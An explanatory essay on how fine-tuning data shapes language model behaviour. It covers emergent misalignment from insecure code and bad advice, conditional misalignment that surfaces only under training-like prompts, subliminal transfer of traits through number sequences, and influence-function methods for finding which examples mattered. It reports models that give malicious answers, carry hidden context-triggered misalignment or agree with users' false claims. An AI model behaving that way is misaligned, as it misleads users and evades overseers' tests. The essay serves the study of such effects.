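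It is less clear that the secure-code set differs from the insecure set only in lacking flaws. Betley and colleagues describe it as a parallel set with secure answers to all 6,000 requests. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the two sets share fewer than 5% of their requests, which anyone can check in the public data. If this is right, the control changed the requests as well as the flaws, and the requests could explain some of the difference in behaviour.

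The general conclusion doesn't depend on that one control. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen harmful datasets, most of them incorrect advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. For twelve of these datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same requests, which produced almost no misalignment. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, but a chance difference between seeds is unlikely to recur across so many models and subjects.

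### What the teaching control missed

The teaching control uses the same code but changes the user's request. Its good result on the eight questions suggested that insecure code doesn't harm a model's character when the user has asked for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) re-examined these models in *Inoculation Prompting* and found two problems with that reading.

The models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the plain requests. They also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the system prompt read "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". That prompt contains no harmful request, and the original model gave no misaligned answers with it, so the trained models weren't simply following an instruction.

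In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test, training GPT-4.1 on the teaching set and on secure code, with seven seeds for each. They asked each model the eight questions 100 times, both in their ordinary form and inside a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The models trained on the teaching set gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the note was present. The models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

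Only one of these four combinations of training and test produced the behaviour. The note alone can't explain it, because the note had no effect on the models trained on secure code. The insecure code alone can't explain it either, because the models trained on it behaved well without the note.

The original claim is therefore too broad. Asking for the flaws prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, and 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that GPT-4.1 reached after training on unrequested flaws. (One can't subtract these figures, because the questions were worded differently.) So apparent intent probably matters. But the claim that training on requested flaws doesn't affect a model's wider behaviour is false for GPT-4.1. It may be nearly true for GPT-4o, the main model in the original experiment, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the note.

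### How a prompt changes what training teaches

Tan and colleagues think the teaching request works the same way as their technique, inoculation prompting. A developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. When tested without that prompt, the trained model almost never gave misaligned answers, though it still wrote insecure code.

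Their explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the trait, so training has less reason to make it general. Suppose the original model gives a token in some insecure line a probability *p* of 0.01 after an ordinary request, and 0.5 after a prompt that calls for insecure code. The prompt then lowers the loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.7, and the push from training is smaller too. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, and for the correct token

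size of the gradient with respect to its score = 1 − *p*

This is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A model that already predicts flawed code in this setting can fit the examples without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In the teaching set, the user's request also leads the model to predict flawed code.

The technique can also separate bundled properties. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on answers to maths problems that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompt was "You always respond in Spanish", the model later gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English if told to be concise, but only 35% with another neutral prompt. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

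Tan and colleagues tested whether the content of an added prompt matters, because a model could learn to show a trait only when it sees the added sentence, whatever that sentence says. They wrote two similar prompts for the insecure-code data. One described a model whose code often has a subtle error, and the other, a placebo, described a model whose users often ask for code. The first prevented most of the misalignment and the second didn't, so the content mattered.

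They also tried changing what a prompt meant to the model. They first trained it to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too. This fits the explanation well, because "You are Alice" can explain the German answers only if the model has already learned to connect Alice with German. But skipping the first stage also removed the training to speak Spanish as Bob, so the control changed two things at once. In a similar experiment with capital letters, "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

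The prompt "You write secure code" brought back misaligned answers in models inoculated with the malicious prompt, which is puzzling because secure code is the opposite of what they were trained to write. The proposed mechanism better explains why a trait doesn't spread to ordinary prompts than which prompts bring it back.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues call the behaviour of the teaching models conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data. They suggest that training can lower the loss by changing a model's general tendencies, by teaching it a habit tied to certain contexts, or both. An intervention may remove the general change but leave the habit.

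This affects how to interpret experiments that dilute bad data. Betley and colleagues report that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. That looks like a threshold below which insecure code doesn't cause broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers and trained at least three models on each mixture. They tested each model with and without a system prompt that asks for answers as a Python string.

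| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the coding prompt, even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers. A researcher who used only the ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that including 10% good data had solved the problem.

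Code and chat look so different that a model might easily keep them apart, so Dubiński and colleagues also trained on recipes in which every fish dish, and no other dish, contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its score on a general test of truthfulness didn't fall. But when the remark "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Harm and fish were bundled in the training data, and the model learned to connect them.

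Later training on good data worked better. After 10,000 helpful chat examples, GPT-4o models that had first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and only 0.41% of their answers were misaligned with the coding prompt. Some of the behaviour remained, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the later training merely hid it. Researchers need to measure the rate in the training context to tell how much of an apparent improvement is real.

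### Did fine-tuning erode earlier safety training?

Giordani (2025) offers a rival account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, arguing that the harmful answers are a return to the habits of the base model and that insecure code teaches the model nothing new about being malicious. Chat models behave well because of their post-training, and fine-tuning may damage what they learned there.

The broadest form of the account predicts that any fine-tuning will cause misalignment. The secure-code models and the twelve matched controls are strong evidence against this. So are the control models trained to comply with harmful requests, because the fine-tuning damaged part of their safety training without making them broadly misaligned.

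Good answers make a weak control because they are often close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them may hardly change the weights. A fairer test uses answers that are harmless but unexpected. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned. Training on harmless but scatological answers produced a rate of 4.52%.

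These results show that harmful examples aren't necessary. They fit the erosion account, since an odd answer pulls a model away from its usual behaviour, but they also fit Tan and colleagues' suggestion that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of bad character. A set of answers that are equally unexpected but suggest a pleasant character, such as kindly answers in an obscure dialect, would help to distinguish the two.

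Ordinary data may also cause damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless answers written by people. The incoherence makes erosion more plausible in that case, but erosion hardly explains the fluent, confident harmful answers that follow training on insecure code.

Giordani himself makes the narrower claim that insecure code in particular works against earlier alignment. He compared three Qwen models: the base model, the chat model made from it, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The base and insecure models gave similar probabilities to harmful answers, while the chat model gave much lower ones. In the deeper layers, the insecure model's activations also moved away from the chat model's and towards the base model's.

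Giordani then used the teaching set to compare gradients. The code was the same in both sets, yet the gradients from plain and teaching requests often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. However, he subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which weakens this evidence. If that average covered both sets, some opposition was guaranteed. For example, 8 and 10 are both positive, but subtracting their average turns them into −1 and 1. The comparison shows that the request changes what the model learns from the code, but not that one kind of request strengthens alignment while the other weakens it. Giordani also says that the gradients alone aren't definitive proof of erosion.

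The most direct test is to fine-tune a model that has had no safety training. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same two sets of code, one insecure and one secure. The resulting models answered every question with code, so the researchers put the questions inside a task about building a web application. The models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, and those trained on secure code did not. The rate of misaligned answers was higher than for chat models tested in the same way.

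Erosion of post-training can't explain that result, because there was none to erode. The exact rates are uncertain, since an answer can be both insecure code and misaligned, as with a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult". Betley and colleagues raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained more than a security flaw. A base model may also have picked up some good behaviour from its pretraining text, which fine-tuning could damage. But the account would then have to say why insecure code damages it and secure code doesn't, which brings back the question of what the flaws teach. (One proposal is that they strengthen an internal "toxic persona".)

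A simpler kind of damage is a loss of ability. A model that has forgotten facts will give more false answers without having become any more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues compared harmful datasets with their matched controls on four behaviours where this could happen, including deception and sycophancy. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise:

shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

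The average shift was 0.261 after harmful data and −0.023 after the controls. Ability test scores fell by 1.36 percentage points after harmful data and rose by 0.14 after the controls, a difference too small to explain the gap in average shift. Loss of ability may matter more for individual models. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift of the eight models and also lost the most ability, 6.67 points.

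Erosion probably contributes to the low rates of misalignment that follow training on odd or low-quality data, but it is a poor explanation for most of the misalignment that insecure code causes.

### Building a control for the flattering answers

In the invented case, the four sets of answers that combine length and tone already separate the effect of flattery from the effects of length and of fine-tuning in general. The finished sets are worth checking by program as well as by eye, because a simple count of shared requests would have revealed the disputed feature of the secure-code set.

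The prompts have to match in length, as well as the answers. If the developer adds a sentence that explains the praise, the control should get a sentence of about the same length that explains nothing, like Tan and colleagues' placebo.

The answers should also be about equally hard for the original model to predict. If its average loss is 2.0 per token on the flattering answers and 0.5 on the plain ones, training on the flattering set will probably change the weights more, regardless of its content. The developer could choose less predictable plain answers, or add a third set that is unusual in some harmless way. But flattering answers may be harder to predict partly because the model rarely flatters, and a control that removed this difference would also remove the property being tested.

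The source of the answers matters too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When Qwen3-32B had written the answers, 21.6% of the trained model's replies to the eight questions were misaligned under that same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written deliberately wrong answers to the same trivia questions, the figure was 11.6%. So if people wrote the flattering answers and a model wrote the plain ones, a difference between the trained models might have little to do with praise.

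If removing the praise lowers the rate of accepted mistakes, the developer should also test mistakes in requests that resemble the training examples. If those examples were mostly about cooking, a user could claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia while asking for a recipe. The developer should give the original model and the control model the same test, or they won't know whether asking for a recipe made agreement more likely.

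Testing only one behaviour can also hide an effect. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but the same models became more discriminatory, with an average shift of 0.18.

The same judge should also score every model's answers, using the same thresholds. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Tan and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50, rather than the usual 30, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Betley and colleagues.

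Even a well-matched control compares whole datasets, so it can't show which of the flattering answers contributed most to the behaviour. It can also match only the properties that somebody has thought to measure, and properties nobody measured can still matter. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

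## Properties that cannot be seen by reading the data

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output takes on a trait of that model, although nothing in the output seems connected to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025, in the study of number lists mentioned above, which *Nature* published in 2026. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell a model, called the teacher, to love owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, called the student, on the rest, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

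The effect can be large, but it varies widely between runs, animals and models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using up to 10,000 sequences and three seeds for each trait. The share of answers that named owls rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. In another set of runs, the average was only 15.4%. The share naming whales rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, but the share naming cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share naming owls rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, and the shares for the other four animals stayed below 1%.

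### From meaning to a shared starting point

Filtering rules out the simplest explanation, that the student's training data mentioned owls. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, and traits still passed to the students. But numbers can have associations, as 666 does, so a teacher told to love owls might pick numbers that any model trained on a lot of text would connect with owls.

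If so, the same numbers should pass the trait to a student built from a different base model. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Liu and colleagues tested every teacher-student pairing of three models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that best fitted the owl prompt according to the student's own probabilities. The table shows how often the students then named owls.

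| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The students trained on another model's numbers predicted at least 96% of the tokens correctly, so a failure to learn the data can't explain the low rates.

These three models also differ in size, vocabulary and pretraining data. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, changed only the starting weights, using a small image classifier and a design from Cloud and colleagues. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and had some extra outputs that its training did not use. The student learned to match those extra outputs on random noise alone. A student that started from the same random weights as the teacher could then recognise digits far better than chance, although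 it had never trained on one, while a student that started from different random weights did no better than chance.

Whether these data carry the trait depends on the student model as well as on the data. The same numbers are "owl data" for Qwen and ordinary numbers for Llama, so a person can't tell from the numbers alone whether they will transmit the trait.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about. Madl's version allows for a step at right angles to the direction of the teacher, which brings the student no closer.

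The reasoning is short if the student trains to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference. Let Δ be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how fast the outputs change as each weight changes. When Δ is small, the outputs differ by about JΔ, and a gradient step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ, entry by entry, and add up the results:

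Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap between the step and Δ is a square, so it can't be negative, and the step never leads away from the teacher. In a model with one output and two weights, where J is (1, 2) and Δ is (3, −1), the outputs differ by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the step goes in the direction (1, 2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap with Δ is still 3 − 2 = 1. If the first weight also affects the model's output about animals, training on numbers will change that output too. When the two models start from different weights, Δ is large and mostly unrelated to owls, so the approximation fails.

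The theorem covers only one very small training step and cannot be used to predict how much of a trait will pass to the student. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas most of these experiments change only its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help to explain the prompted case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a single direction added to the teacher's activations. When they removed this direction while the teacher generated its numbers, with the prompt still in place, the students hardly acquired the trait.

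Whether a trait passes on also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues compared three language models and found that the trait passed on only when they trained a small set of added weights (low-rank fine-tuning) with an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Training all the weights on the same kind of data did not increase the trait. A developer who tries only one of these methods could wrongly conclude that the data are harmless, or that they are harmful under any training method.

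### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

One proposal is that certain numbers are tied to certain words inside the model. A language model scores each possible next token using a list of values specific to that token. There are far more tokens than values in each list, so the lists overlap, and making one token more probable also raises the probability of others. Zur and colleagues called this token entanglement. In their example, as Amjith and colleagues report it, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt can make the model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls might therefore write "087" more often, and a student trained on that output might become more likely to say "owl".

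Schrodi and colleagues instead pointed to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would output different tokens. After "37, 24," a teacher that prefers owls might output 71 where one that prefers cats would output 52, though both would then output a comma. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out of the loss weakened it.

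The best test between the two accounts comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait. Blank and colleagues report that the trait still passed on, so transmission doesn't require entangled tokens in the data. The entanglement account also predicts that a student should say "cat" more often in answer to any question about animals. But in Amjith and colleagues' study, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers about an animal they love and in none about an animal they hate.

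Divergence tokens are defined as the places where the trait changes the teacher's choice, which partly explains why training on them transmits the trait. The fact that these few positions are enough to transmit it is still informative, but finding them does not explain why a changed number makes the student prefer owls.

Madl tested entanglement more directly, in a different kind of experiment, and found that it can be decisive. The teacher favoured one word, such as "seven", and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that word. The student's probability of saying "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Leaving out the 100 tokens most entangled with the word, which included "eight" and "nine", cut the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. Editing the word's list so that it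 no longer overlapped with its neighbours' lists also removed the effect, but a placebo edit did not.

This effect was as strong in a student from another developer's model (0.58) as in one that shared the teacher's base (0.53). The result differs from the table above because "eight" and "nine" are related to "seven" in almost any model trained on ordinary text, so the student doesn't need the teacher's starting weights to pick up the hint. Changing the base model is therefore a good way to tell the two mechanisms apart.

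Madl then tried number sequences like those of Cloud and colleagues, with a favourite digit as the trait. The probability of that digit rose from 0.015% to 1.7%, and removing the overlap eliminated the rise. Entanglement can therefore matter in number sequences too, though the effect was small, and Madl accepts that divergence tokens may carry most of a preference. A digit is also an easy case, because 36 of its 40 nearest neighbours were number tokens, while "owl" has no such close neighbours among numbers.

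Entanglement explains very little about how sycophancy passes from teacher to student. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims and left words of agreement and correction out of the student's loss. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and 59% when Madl also left out the neighbours of those words. The prompts contained users' claims, so the data were related to the trait. Still, a developer can't assume that deleting phrases such as "you're right" from the training answers removes the tendency to agree.

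### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues propose that the trait builds up through many small pushes in roughly the same direction. They start from what they call the preference gap, which compares how probable a sequence is under the trait prompt and under neutral prompts:

gap = log P(sequence, given the trait prompt) − average log P(sequence, given neutral prompts)

A teacher model given the trait prompt writes sequences that are, on average, more probable with that prompt than without it, though many individual sequences are less probable with it.

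The gap is a sum over tokens, and a few tokens account for much of it. In two sets of sequences, one from a malicious teacher and one from an owl-loving teacher, the five largest contributions made up on average about 71% and 67% of the total, ignoring signs. In a sequence of 35 tokens, for example, five might contribute +0.6, −0.5, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, while fifteen contribute +0.03 each and the other fifteen −0.03 each. Ignoring signs, the first five add up to 2.1 out of 3.0, or 70%. With signs, the gap is only 0.5, because some of the largest contributions count against the trait.

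The figures describe how unevenly the difference in probability is spread within a sequence. They don't mean that five tokens cause 71% of the student's misaligned answers, or that the same five tokens matter in every sequence. The unevenness fits the finding that divergence tokens are few, but it may also partly reflect the format, since commas and spaces are easy to predict under any prompt.

A single sequence's gap predicts little about its effect on the student. The correlation between the gap and the change after one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a model on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its model's total drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. This pattern fits a weak signal that accumulates, although averaging over groups would raise a correlation anyway, and each group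 had only one run.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied a simplified version of subliminal learning in which the student learns only a single steering direction. When the student was given the teacher's full probabilities for every token, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the teacher's direction almost exactly. When it was given only the tokens the teacher had picked, even tens of thousands of sequences were not enough. Each pick is a noisy sign of the underlying probabilities, just as one roll of a loaded die reveals little about how the die is loaded.

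The strongest evidence that the gap matters comes from experiments that changed it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from the same owl-loving teacher and replaced part of the data after each pass. The students named owls in 1.7% of answers when the replacements were picked at random, and in 96.1% when they were picked for having the largest gap under the student's current weights. In another experiment, they ranked a cat-loving teacher's numbers by their gap for owls. Students trained on the top two sixths named owls about 16% of the time, and those trained on the other four sixths less than 1%, though with one run each. Selecting data can therefore create a hidden property that was not in the teacher's prompt.

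The evidence that drift itself causes the behaviour is weaker. Liu and colleagues measure drift by the probability the student assigns to a fixed set of answers about animals, which is close to measuring the preference itself. Penalising drift towards owls during training cut the rate of owl answers from 15.4% to 2.0%, while penalising drift in a random direction cut it only to 13.0%. But penalising drift in a direction found after shuffling the animal labels cut it to 2.6%, so the benefit doesn't depend on using the exact owl direction.

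### Making the source a variable

A developer who lists candidate causes by reading the data will miss any that can be found only by knowing where the data came from. In the invented case, suppose the flattering answers came from a copy of the chat model that was prompted to please users, and the plain ones came from an ordinary copy. Even if the developer matched the two sets for length, topic and accuracy, they would still come from different copies.

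The developer could have each copy write both flattering and plain answers, train a model on each of the four sets, and see whether agreement with mistakes follows the praise or the writer. If it follows the writer, the developer could repeat the test with a writer built on a different base model and given the same prompt. An effect that disappears probably depends on the shared starting point, while one that remains probably comes from something in the text that other models can learn too. The source can matter in this second way without subliminal learning. In Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiment, for example, Qwen's wrong answers did more harm to GPT-4.1 than its own wrong answers did, the opposite of what we would expect if the harm depended on a shared starting point.

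Rewriting the answers may not remove the source's influence. Madl cites work by Gisler and colleagues in which a trait persisted after paraphrasing that kept the meaning. The rewriting model also becomes a new source, so the developer should use the same model to rewrite both the flattering and the plain answers.

Testing whether a teacher model's trait caused its students' behaviour requires a separate control, such as a teacher with the opposite trait. Amjith and colleagues compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of the cat-hating teachers and 8% for the original model. The students mainly picked up the topic, so "a preference for cats" describes the cause too narrowly. For the colour crimson, however, the rates were 65% and 3%, so the teacher's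 attitude did matter there.

A source may also pass on a trait through one kind of data but not another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training on maths solutions from a teacher model that favoured owls raised the rate of owl answers from 1.1% to 18.7%, while training on its code did not raise it. Finding no effect from a teacher's code therefore doesn't show that its other output won't pass on the trait.

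Egan and colleagues turn this variation into a method for finding an unknown trait. They keep the teacher fixed, have it write datasets for several tasks, and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. They then look for a direction that all the weight changes share, assuming that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way while the skills differ. The method always returns some direction, and a harmless habit of the teacher could be just as consistent as a harmful trait, so they treat it as a screening tool. Repeating it with a neutral copy of the teacher would help separate the two, if there is a record of which model wrote each dataset and with what prompt.

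## Estimating which examples mattered

A developer with no particular property in mind can start with individual examples. Removing each of 1,000 answers in turn and retraining with ten seeds would take 10,000 runs, and the effect of a single answer would usually be too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds. Training data attribution methods estimate these effects without a separate run for every example.

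The best known of these methods use influence functions. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, and Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled them to language models with billions of parameters in 2023.

### What an influence function calculates

An influence function estimates how some measure of the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted very slightly more. The formula is

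influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights after training.
- *z* is one training example, and L(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on it.
- *f*(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of answers that accept a user's mistake.
- ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights.
- H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every weight. It records the curvature of the average training loss, or how fast each entry of its gradient changes as each weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
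- ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

If *z* has a positive influence, giving it more weight should raise the measure *f*. The measure has to vary smoothly with the weights, so a simple count of accepted mistakes won't work.

The inverse Hessian appears because the rest of the data resists any change. When the average training loss is at its lowest point, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Giving *z* a little extra weight, ε, adds a push of −ε∇L(*z*, θ). As the weights move, the loss on the data as a whole starts to rise, which creates a push in the other direction. For a small move Δθ, that opposing push has size HΔθ, and the weights settle where the two balance:

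HΔθ = −ε∇L(*z*, θ), so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ)

Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of *f* converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation, which assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption is true of large language models, so the formula is only a guide for them.

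Suppose a model has two weights that affect the behaviour equally, so ∇*f* is (1, 1). The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. One training example pushes the first weight up with a force of 4, and another pushes the second weight up with a force of 1. Their influences are 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The weaker push has five times the effect because changing the second weight raises the loss on the rest of the data much less.

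### A model with one weight

The simplest case is a model that fits a single number θ to the data 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(*z* − θ)² on each. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 5. Let the behaviour *f* be θ itself, which makes its gradient 1. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is θ − 9 = −4, and the curvature is 1, so the influence of the 9 is

−1 × 1 × (−4) = 4

Each example has a weight of 1/3 in the average loss, so removing the 9 changes its weight by −1/3. The estimated shift is 4 × (−1/3) ≈ −1.33. The true shift is −2, since the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

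The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature with all three numbers present. Removing the 9 leaves 2/3 of the curvature, and −1.33 ÷ (2/3) = −2. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be 0.1% too small for removing one of them and 20% too small for removing 200 together. In a neural network the curvature also changes as the weights move, so the error is harder to predict.

### Approximating the Hessian

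A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer could store, let alone invert. The usual approximation is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, explain how it works:

1. Treat each layer separately and ignore any curvature that involves two layers.
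2. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the gradient at its output. Assume that these two quantities vary independently. The layer's curvature then splits into two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs.
3. Keep the directions that these tables pick out, but measure the curvature along each one from the real training gradients. This corrects some of the error from step 2.

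For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries. The two smaller tables have 16 million each, and a program can invert them separately.

Gradient similarity is an approximation that needs less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It measures how closely the push from a training example lines up with the direction that would increase the behaviour. In the model with two weights, multiplying the lists without the Hessian gives scores of 4 and 1, which reverses the true order. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the pushes and ignores their size, gives both examples the same score. Leaving out the Hessian can therefore change the ranking, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does so in practice.

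### Influence in one fixed run

EK-FAC and gradient similarity use the finished model and don't account for the order of the training data. This is a weakness if the claim concerns one released model rather than training runs in general. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence of each example in a particular run. It fixes the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that the model's behaviour depends only on how much each example counts.

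Their program first runs the training forwards, then works back from the last step to the first. At each step, it calculates how giving an example in that batch slightly more weight would have changed the model's next state, and how that change would have affected the final behaviour through the remaining steps. Adding up an example's contributions gives the exact rate at which the behaviour changes with that example's weight, without needing a Hessian or requiring training to have reached a minimum of the loss.

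To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they removed 1% of the instruction data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share removed rose to 20%, because it extrapolates from a rate of change, which is less accurate for larger changes. Because the sets were random, the test gives less information about how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing all the most influential examples at once.

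For each measure of behaviour, the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of measures, so a developer who cares only about the average over 500 test questions needs one pass instead of 500. The method also requires that small changes to the training data have smooth effects, which isn't true of some standard training recipes. The simplest remedy is to start the analysis after a few hundred steps, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data.

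For a claim about training in general, the developer could repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

### Which bad advice mattered most

Influence scores are estimates, so the best way to check them is to change the training data based on the scores and retrain. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

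To calculate influence, they sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model. Their measure of behaviour weighted each answer by how far its score was from that question's average. This contrasts misaligned answers with better answers to the same question, so training examples don't get high influence scores just for teaching the model to give advice or write in English.

They then removed 20% of the examples and trained again. They ran each version of the experiment 12 times, combining four initialisation seeds with three data orders. As a baseline, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

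| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | barely changed |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The effect of removing 20% of the bad answers varied by almost 15 percentage points depending on which ones the researchers removed, so the bad answers didn't all contribute equally. The number of training steps doesn't explain this difference, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to make up for those they had removed. Ranking examples by length or loss predicted little.

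The 40% is as informative as the difference. Without the most influential fifth of the data, the model was still almost as misaligned as before, so the remaining examples were enough to produce most of the behaviour. A developer could not have fixed the model by deleting only that fifth.

Even the least influential examples caused some misalignment. The researchers sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained separate models on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth, though still well above zero. Removing mild examples probably raises the rate because more extreme ones then make up a larger share of the data. Part of the difference between groups may come from how well each one teaches the task. Models trained on the least influential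 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all the data.

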